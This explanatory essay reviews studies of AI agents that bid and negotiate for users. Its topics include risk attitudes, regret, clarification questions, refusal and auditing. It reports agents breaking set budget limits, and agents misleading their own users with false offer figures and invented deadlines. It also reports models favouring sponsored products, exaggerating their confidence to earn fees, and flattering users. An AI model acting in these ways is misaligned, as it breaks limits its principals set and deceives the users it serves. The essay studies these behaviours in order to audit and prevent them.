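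Employees did not reliably notice when they had the weaker model. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight employees had Opus in one of the mixed versions and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could easily be chance, but the group is too small to rule out a real preference for Opus.

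An agent that ignored its user's attitude to risk might be even harder to detect. A user can compare two prices for a bicycle, but she can't tell from a completed sale how close her agent came to losing it. The published account of Project Deal doesn't report anyone's attitude to risk, so it can't show whether cautious employees got cautious agents.

An agent may never learn some of what its user wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and their agents then traded books for them. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It blames the market's shortcomings mostly on what the agents didn't know about their users, and less on how the agents traded.

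Agents can also give up an attitude to risk that they have understood. Okada and colleagues paired their agents and had each pair search at the midpoint of its members' choices. Like people in the same task, the agents moved toward their partners, but the cautious agent moved further, whereas among people the bolder partner did. When cautious agents worked with bold ones, their average choice was 5.7, which was bolder than the 5.1 or so that an even compromise would have produced. Predators caught these pairs in 42% of rounds, although searching at the midpoint would have put the cautious agents in more danger even if they had not changed their choices.

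The agents did not represent users or bargain over a price, and Okada and colleagues tested only one model. Still, if two business partners' agents had to agree on a shared investment, a similar drift could lead the cautious partner's agent to accept too much risk, even if it had followed her instructions perfectly when acting alone.

AI agents can break even firm limits. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over cars, electronics and real estate. They told buyers' agents to get the lowest price and reject anything over budget, and sellers' agents never to accept less than the wholesale cost. Some agents broke these limits, and other buyers' agents paid more than the retail price. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain tests, some of the older models also broke their limits by accepting contracts that lost money.

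The budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. For a car that retails at $10,000 and costs the dealer $8,000, the lowest budget would be $6,400. With that budget, the agents should never reach a deal, because any price would break at least one side's limit. A builder could use impossible negotiations like this as a simple test, since any deal would be an error.

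### Attitudes added by the model

In the same experiments, buyers' agents with large budgets conceded more readily, although they were still instructed to get the lowest possible price. Agents with smaller budgets got significantly larger discounts on the same products, perhaps partly because an agent that obeys a tight budget can accept only low prices. But if a large budget makes an agent concede sooner, a user who would pay $12,000 for the car could get the same kind of deal as a timid buyer, just because she stated her limit honestly.

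If a user understates her limit, the agent could reject an offer she would have accepted. A builder could instead give the model a target price and let a separate program check offers against her true limit.

Models may also make cautious offers without being asked to. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, two language models and a program that calculates its offers. They took turns proposing trades of colored chips in groups of three players of the same kind. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. The other colors were worth between 10 cents and $1, and each player's values for them were private.

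Suppose a player has five blue chips, each worth 20 cents to her, and wants to trade them for green chips. Ignoring later turns, the table shows her prospects if each of the other two players accepts any trade that benefits them.

| Green chips she asks for | Gain if someone accepts | Chance that someone accepts | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.50 | 80% | $1.20 |
| 6 | $2.00 | 69% | $1.38 |
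| 7 | $2.50 | 56% | $1.39 |
| 8 | $3.00 | 40% | $1.19 |

A risk-neutral player asks for seven, while a player with the square-root curve asks for five. The program behaved like the risk-neutral player. It used the other players' past decisions to estimate their values, then made the offer with the highest average gain. Qian and colleagues call it a Bayesian agent, after the rule for updating probabilities from evidence. Other players often rejected its demanding offers, but groups of these agents still achieved 74% to 80% of the highest possible total gain.

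The language models made more generous offers, which other models usually accepted. In games with three colors, they achieved up to 62% of the possible gain, compared with 59% for people. The two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, so newer ones may bargain differently.

A cautious user would want generous offers, but these models had no cautious user. They may have been trying to seem agreeable, or they may have misjudged what the others would accept. An agent with this habit would suit a user who wanted to ask for five green chips, but not one who wanted to ask for seven. The models also bargained only with models like themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would give away to a tougher opponent.

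When Okada and colleagues gave Llama no personality, it was more cautious than the average person. Its estimated attitude to risk also varied only about half as much between runs as people's attitudes varied between individuals. An agent given no instructions about risk may therefore be slightly too cautious for an average user and much too cautious for a bold one.

The user's presence can change an agent's behavior too. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games. In some negotiations, the agent started with a written description of what its user wanted. In others, it had to ask the user what they wanted, and the user could also respond during the talks and had to approve the deal. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user.

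On average, agents with a user present made more aggressive opening offers and earned 13.7% more. Among games about the price of a single item, the gain was 36% in one, 12% in another about a bicycle and 1% in a third about a used car. The gain was not significant in two games where the players had to work out which goods each of them valued most. The average gain disappeared when the user replied only with stock phrases such as "I'll leave it to you", and it was about half as large when the user spoke up only at the start. The gain therefore depended on what the user said, and a real person might give worse advice than GPT-5.6 Terra did.

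The agents also misled or wrongly pressured their own users in 14.3% of the games with a user. One agent told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Another said it would finalize a deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. This behavior did not improve the results, and it continued even when the user gave only stock replies.

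False urgency could particularly harm a cautious user. In the earlier example, the cautious user with an offer of $40 should ask for $50 if the chance of a walkout is 5%, but not if it is 10%. If it is really 5% and her agent makes it sound like 10%, she will accept the $40 and end up $1.83 worse off by her own valuation. The agent's false claim would have caused her choice, even though it would look like a result of her caution. Pan and colleagues used simulated users, so their results don't show how often real people would give in to such pressure.

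### Users who overrule a better negotiator

Users may also reject an agent's good advice. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three chip games in groups of three, with a different kind of AI help in each game. An adviser suggested a move and let the player decide. A coach commented on the move a player planned to make. A delegate made the move itself. All three used the same model with the same instructions for playing well, and this model had outperformed people when it played alone. On each turn, players could use the help or act by themselves.

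Of the players, 44% liked the adviser best and only 19% liked the delegate best. Yet groups earned the most when they had access to a delegate, the only kind of help that significantly raised a group's total earnings. The AI's proposals created more value than the players' own in all three games. But players with the adviser or the coach often changed or ignored the AI's proposals and went back to trading much as people do without help.

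This is a problem for any agent that corrects its user by making suggestions. Users may like having the final say but use it to undo most of the improvement. Builders therefore shouldn't treat high satisfaction scores as evidence that users are getting better deals.

But the results don't show that players who kept control were acting against their own interests. Zhu and colleagues report only suggestive evidence that delegating helped the individual player. Some of the benefit went to other people, because a delegate's proposals gave everyone better trades to choose from. Players who were not using the AI earned 21.6% more when others in their group delegated. A player could therefore keep control of her own moves and still gain from the others' delegating.

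Some players may also have changed the proposals for good reasons. Zhu and colleagues say that players brought the proposals closer to "risk-averse social norms". Suppose that, in the earlier example, an adviser suggests asking for seven green chips and a player with the square-root curve asks for five. She gives up 19 cents on average but is 19 cents better off by her own valuation. Another player might make the same change because she wrongly thinks nobody would accept seven. Total earnings would fall equally in both cases, but only the second player would have made a mistake.

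As in an auction, an adviser could help tell these players apart by showing the odds next to each proposal. The odds would also help a user decide whether to delegate, since she could see how much risk the agent would take for her.

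## Choosing when the agent obeys, asks, corrects or refuses

Suppose the lens bidder tells her agent, "Bid around $60. I'd kick myself if it went for $62." As before, she values the lens at $80 and has two rivals. The agent can handle her request in seven steps: record the mandate, separate her beliefs from her tastes, correct any false belief openly, state what the taste costs, ask her about it if the stakes are high enough, act, and report the result. The early steps take little effort and can make later ones unnecessary. For example, if she has only miscounted her rivals, the agent won't need to ask about regret.

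### From the mandate to the facts

The mandate should state her value for the lens, a maximum price, her own words about risk, the agent's interpretation of them, and what the agent may change without asking. Agents follow numerical limits more reliably than verbal ones. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI models that recommended purchases and found that a numerical price cap restrained most of the capable ones far more reliably than a request for the cheapest option.

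Recording a mandate takes the user's time, and she may not know how she feels about losing until she faces a real auction. If she records the mandate on a nervous day, her mood that day could affect her bids for months. The agent should therefore let her see and edit the mandate, and ask her to confirm it again after a set period.

The agent can identify which parts of the user's request it can check by separating her beliefs from her tastes. But the tests for this are imperfect, and some attitudes are neither beliefs nor tastes. The agent can estimate the probability that she would stand by her regret if she knew all the facts, instead of classifying it as one or the other.

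Correcting a false belief is the least controversial step, if the agent does it openly and says where its facts come from. But the agent may be wrong. If she correctly counts two rivals and the agent persuades her that there are three, the mistake costs her the same 87 cents as her own miscount would have. Many auction sites don't reveal the number of bidders, so the agent should say when its count is an estimate.

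If the agent tells the user how much money her attitude to risk costs her, she can reject a bad trade without giving up control, but this may not be enough. *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025) cites earlier work in which showing bidders the probabilities improved their bids only when they also got informative feedback afterwards.

### What each error would cost

The agent must choose between bidding $60 and $53.33 without knowing whether her regret is a real cost. Assume losers always see the winning price. If the regret is real, it costs her 50 cents per dollar missed, as before, so the $60 bid is worth $14.62 to her and the $53.33 bid is worth $13.51. Correcting her would then cost her $1.11. If she would disown the regret on reflection, only profit counts, and bidding $60 as she wishes would cost her 87 cents.

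| Bid | Loss if she stands by the regret | Loss if she would disown it |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0 | $0.87 |
| $53.33 | $1.11 | $0 |
| $57.14 | $0.21 | $0.27 |

Let p be the probability that she stands by it. Correcting loses $1.11 × p on average, and carrying out her wish loses $0.87 × (1 − p). The two losses are equal when p is 0.87 / (0.87 + 1.11), or about 44%. If p is higher, the agent should bid $60.

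The threshold changes if one error does further harm. Suppose a user stands by her regret and loses trust in her agent when she finds that it bid $53.33. If that loss of trust is as bad for her as losing another dollar, the threshold falls to about 29%.

The last row, a bid of $57.14, is a compromise that is best if the agent thinks both cases are equally likely. It loses about 24 cents on average, compared with 43 cents for the $60 bid and 56 cents for the $53.33 bid. However, the user didn't ask for it. She might accept $57.14 if she said "around $60", but if she ordered exactly $60, the calculation does not justify overruling her.

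### When a question is worth asking

At even odds, an agent choosing between the two main bids would pick $60 and lose 43 cents on average. A clear answer from the user would remove that loss, so it is worth 43 cents. If her answer is right only nine times in ten, it is worth about 33 cents. On a contract 1,000 times as large, worth $80,000 to her, a clear answer is worth about $430 if the loss grows in proportion.

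A question that takes a minute costs 33 cents if her time is worth $20 an hour. At that cost, asking about one lens is barely worthwhile, and it isn't worthwhile at all if the agent may use the compromise bid, because the answer is then worth only 24 cents. Asking about the contract is clearly worthwhile. So is asking once about a taste that will affect 20 lenses, where the answer would be worth more than $8.

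In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents that follow this rule, asking only when the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the burden of asking. They compared it with the common practice of asking whenever the agent's confidence falls below a threshold. An agent using a threshold would treat the lens and the contract alike, because it is equally unsure about both. In tests that included shopping and flight booking, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

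Asking is less useful when the user can easily correct the agent afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes this into account. In household planning tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. If the auction site lets bidders change their bids until the close, the agent can bid $60, tell the user, and let her lower it. If the first bid is final, the agent has to ask before bidding.

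A builder can't rely on a stronger model to ask when it should. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked for fewer clarifications as they put more effort into reasoning.

### Wording the message

If the agent does ask, it could send something like this:

> You have two rivals for this lens. A $60 bid would win about 81% of the time and leave you $20 ahead if it won. A $53.33 bid would win about 64% of the time and leave you $26.67 ahead if it won. The higher bid raises your chance of winning by 17 percentage points but lowers your average profit by 87 cents. You said you'd hate to see the lens go for $62. How would you feel if you won at $60 and the next bid was $40? Your bid will be $60 unless you change it by 6 p.m. If you win, we earn a 10% commission, which is $6 at the higher price and $5.33 at the lower one.

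Describing the higher bid as "17 points more chance of winning for 87 cents" makes it sound like a bargain. The agent could just as truthfully say that this bid cuts her profit from a win by a quarter or nearly halves her risk of losing the lens. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) makes the general point that a response can be accurate, balanced and unbiased and still steer the user toward a particular action.

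There may be no neutral wording. Totals over 100 auctions ($1,620 against $1,707) would help a firm that buys 100 lenses, but they would push a person who buys one toward a total profit she won't earn. The default bid and the order of the options may influence her too. A provider can measure the effect by randomly assigning users different accurate versions. If 70% choose $60 after one version and 40% after another, the wording changes the answer for at least 30% of users, and the provider shouldn't record those answers as settled tastes.

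The choice of question can also steer the user. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, simulated shoppers choosing between two products, one of them sponsored. One AI model asked the shopper a question, and another recommended a product without being told about the sponsor. When Li told the first model to ask about the sponsored product's main strength but not its rival's, the sponsored product's share of recommendations rose from 40% to 70%, even though the shoppers answered truthfully. Merely telling the first model that the platform would profit from the sponsored product had no effect.

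The 40 cases were small and artificial, but a bidding agent could easily produce the same effect by asking how the user would feel about missing a bargain and never about overpaying. The message above asks about overpaying because she has already mentioned missing out.

### When to refuse

An agent should rarely refuse an order because of the user's attitude to risk. Even if she orders a $90 bid for a lens she said was worth $80 to her, the lens is most likely worth more to her than that, so the agent should ask. If she confirms the order, the agent should place the bid, because the money is hers. Refusing would protect her very little, since she could still place the bid by hand, without the agent's information about the odds.

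The agent should refuse if the bid would be unlawful or if carrying out the user's wish requires deceiving the other side. It should also refuse to exceed a limit that she earlier told it to hold even against her own later orders, such as a $500 monthly limit she set because she knows she gets carried away. The mandate should specify how she can lift the limit, for example by waiting a day, because otherwise the agent can't tell a change of mind from the impulse she wanted to guard against.

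### Changing what the user learns

The agent could instead hide the winning price. If that removed her regret completely, bidding $53.33 would leave her $2.44 better off than bidding $60 with the price revealed. That is more than twice what she gains when the agent chooses the right bid.

Hiding the winning price has drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. She can use winning prices to learn what lenses sell for and to check her agent. Without them, if the agent kept bidding $45, she would see only that she often lost. The case for hiding prices is weaker for someone who bids only once, because feedback had no systematic effect on the one-off bids that Katuščák and colleagues studied.

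As a compromise, the agent could keep every price on record, show any of them on request, and otherwise send only a monthly summary of her total profit and the average winning price. She would still have access to the information without getting a message about each missed bargain. The agent should let her choose whether to use this arrangement, because hiding prices on its own initiative would also hide evidence about its performance.

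The auction site has its own interest in what bidders learn. In Filiz and Ozbay's theory, sellers gain from loser regret (over missing a bargain) but lose from winner regret (over paying too much), so a seller would like bidders to see the bargains they missed but not the amounts they overpaid. Hejazi Nia (2017), in *Social Big Data Analytics of Consumer Choices*, estimated from eBay data that notifications designed to eliminate bidders' regret could raise eBay's revenue by 24%. The two results needn't conflict if winner regret affected eBay bids more than loser regret did, but Hejazi Nia's figure comes from a model, not a trial. An agent can guard against selective feedback by reporting both missed profits and overpayments, or neither.

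### Whether delegating removes the regret

Handing the decision to an agent may reduce regret, because people regret outcomes they feel responsible for. In *Delegating Decisions*, Steffel and Williams (2017) asked 196 people to imagine disliking an ice cream flavor and rate how responsible they would feel on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.91 if they had chosen the flavor themselves and 4.52 if they had let the server choose. In other experiments, people delegated difficult choices partly to avoid this responsibility, even when the person choosing for them had no special expertise.

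In *Does the Endowment Effect Justify Legal Intervention?*, Arlen and Tontrup (2015) argue that people are reluctant to trade away things they own largely because they expect to regret the trade. Most of their subjects overcame this reluctance and traded when they acted through an agent.

For the lens bidder, a bid of $53.33 becomes better than $60 if her regret weight falls from 0.5 to below about 0.22. The ice cream ratings suggest a smaller drop, to about 0.36 if regret falls in proportion to responsibility, which would make her best bid about $58.50. This estimate is rough because the ratings were for an imagined dessert and a human server, and people may not shift responsibility to software in the same way.

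Asking her to choose the bid may undo the relief. If she picks $53.33 after seeing the odds and the item sells for $62, she is again responsible for missing it. An agent that serves a regretful user should therefore prefer to ask one general question in advance, such as how much average profit she would give up to avoid missed bargains, rather than ask her to decide before every auction. She is still responsible for the policy, but she probably feels each loss less.

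### Bids that serve the provider or the seller

A provider that earns a 10% commission makes $4.86 on average from the $60 bid and $3.41 from the $53.33 bid. The higher bid earns the provider $1.45 more but lowers the user's average profit by 87 cents. Such a provider could claim that its agent respects the user when it obeys every high bid driven by fear of losing, and that it cares for the user when it corrects every bid that is too low. A warning sign is that the agent's corrections almost always increase the provider's commission.

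This conflict already affects chatbots. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* that most of the models they tested put the company's revenue ahead of the user's welfare when the two conflicted. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, recommended a more expensive sponsored product 83% of the time. When users accept an agent's suggestions, that doesn't show the suggestions are good for them. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) report in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* two experiments in which 2,012 people chose books. Persuasion by AI nearly tripled how often people chose sponsored books, compared with ordinary search placement.

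An auditor can test for a conflict of interest by switching the incentive on and off and keeping everything else the same. *CAVEAT* (2026) does this for shopping agents. With sponsored placement, one version of GPT-5.6 made the best purchase 63.3% of the time instead of 100%. When a worse product moved into a sponsored slot, the agent bought it in 48 of 60 trials, up from none. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a "Sponsored" tag made agents less likely to buy a product, while an "Overall Pick" tag made them much more likely to, so an auditor can't assume the direction of the effect. To test a bidding agent, the auditor can run the same auctions with and without a commission and compare the agent's bids, questions and wording of messages.

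The auditor has to read the whole conversation. In Li's simulation, an AI judge reviewed 20 recommendations that followed one-sided questions. It rated all 20 as consistent with the evidence, although five left the shopper clearly worse off. The judge detected the problem only when it assessed whether the question had covered both products' strengths.

An agent can favor sellers even when nobody pays it to. Priyanshu and colleagues gave agents access to the emails or profiles of invented users who made identical requests for flights, health insurance or graduate programs. Eight of the 13 models systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect overall, with a $198 gap on flights.

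A wealthy traveler may want a better seat, so a price gap between the flights recommended to wealthy and poor users doesn't prove harm by itself. The gap is much harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The gaps for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were only about $20. Hiding the user's finances from the agent removed most of the gap, whereas hiding other details, such as the user's job, often left it unchanged or widened it.

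The same design can be used to audit a bidding agent. The auditor gives it two users with the same $80 value, the same stated attitude to risk and the same rivals, but puts investment statements in one inbox and overdue bills in the other. The bids should match. If the mandate doesn't state an attitude to risk, the bids could legitimately differ, but the richer user's would be lower under economists' usual assumption that wealth makes people less cautious about a given sum. An agent that bids more for her is probably treating what she can afford as what the lens is worth to her.

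### Agents that misjudge or flatter

Every number in the message to the user depends on the agent's estimates. If the agent estimates a 30% chance that she stands by her regret when the true chance is 60%, it will correct her bid, and she will be 32 cents worse off on average than if it had obeyed.

An agent may also misreport odds it has been given. In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), an AI model earned a fee whenever a user let it do a task. The researchers told the model its true chance of success, but it still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculated that this exaggeration eliminated 68% of what the user could have gained from delegating. Most of that loss would remain even if the user knew how the model exaggerated, because its reports no longer distinguished easy tasks from hard ones.

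They then gave the model real mathematics questions and asked for its confidence inside and outside the game. Its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points outside the game and by 19.2 points inside it. An auditor can make the same comparison by asking the bidding agent for its chance of winning twice, once as a plain forecasting question and once when the provider earns a fee if the user goes ahead. Any consistent difference between the two answers comes from the incentive.

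The auditor should also compare the agent's forecasts with its results. A well-calibrated agent that gave itself a 64% chance of winning each of 50 auctions would usually win between 25 and 39 of them. That range is wide enough to hide a moderate bias, so a provider should pool the results of many users.

An agent may give a user false numbers to flatter her, even when no fee is involved. Arghal and colleagues note that the standard practice of training models on human feedback can make them sycophantic, meaning that they tell users what they want to hear. A flattering agent would tell a nervous user that $60 is a smart bid and a bargain hunter that $45 is. An agent can obey a user without flattering her by placing her $60 bid and still telling her that it costs 87 cents.

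To test for flattery, the auditor gives the agent the same auction twice, once with a user who is eager to bid high and once with a user who is eager to bid low. The bids may differ, but the agent should quote the same odds and costs both times. In a second test, the user objects to the 64% figure without offering new information. The agent should keep the figure and let her choose the bid.

### Too many questions, and users who leave

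A question worth asking by itself may still be a mistake if other agents need the same person's attention. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model a manager whose agents each handle a different purchase. An agent can search old records for a missing detail, ask the manager, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. They show that no ranking of questions based on each agent separately is optimal, because each question delays the others. In 864 simulated cases, their coordinated method cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

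Their model also suggests how bidding agents should handle questions to the user. An agent with other work to do can often ask early and keep working while it waits. If it finds the answer in the user's records, it should withdraw the question. It should also ask about an $80,000 contract before asking about a lens.

An auditor can log what the agent would have bid without each of the user's answers and what it bid afterwards. If the answers almost never change the bid, the agent is asking too many questions. The auditor also needs to check a sample of bids the agent placed without asking, since an agent that never asks would pass the first test.

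Some users will switch the agent off if it corrects them or asks them questions. Many are already wary. In Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*, a survey of online adults in the US, UK and Canada, three-quarters said they were uncomfortable letting an AI agent complete a purchase and pay, even with preset spending limits. Loss of control was one of their main concerns.

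Suppose the agent saves each user $5 of effort per auction, and correcting bids gains the user another 87 cents. If the corrections drive away more than about 15% of users, they leave users worse off on average. The provider can measure this by randomly assigning users to an agent that corrects bids within their mandates or one that only states the cost, then comparing how many users leave and what those users then bid by hand.

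But the number of users who stay is a poor target by itself, because an agent that flatters people may keep them longest. The provider should measure the profits and later regrets of everyone in both groups, including those who left.
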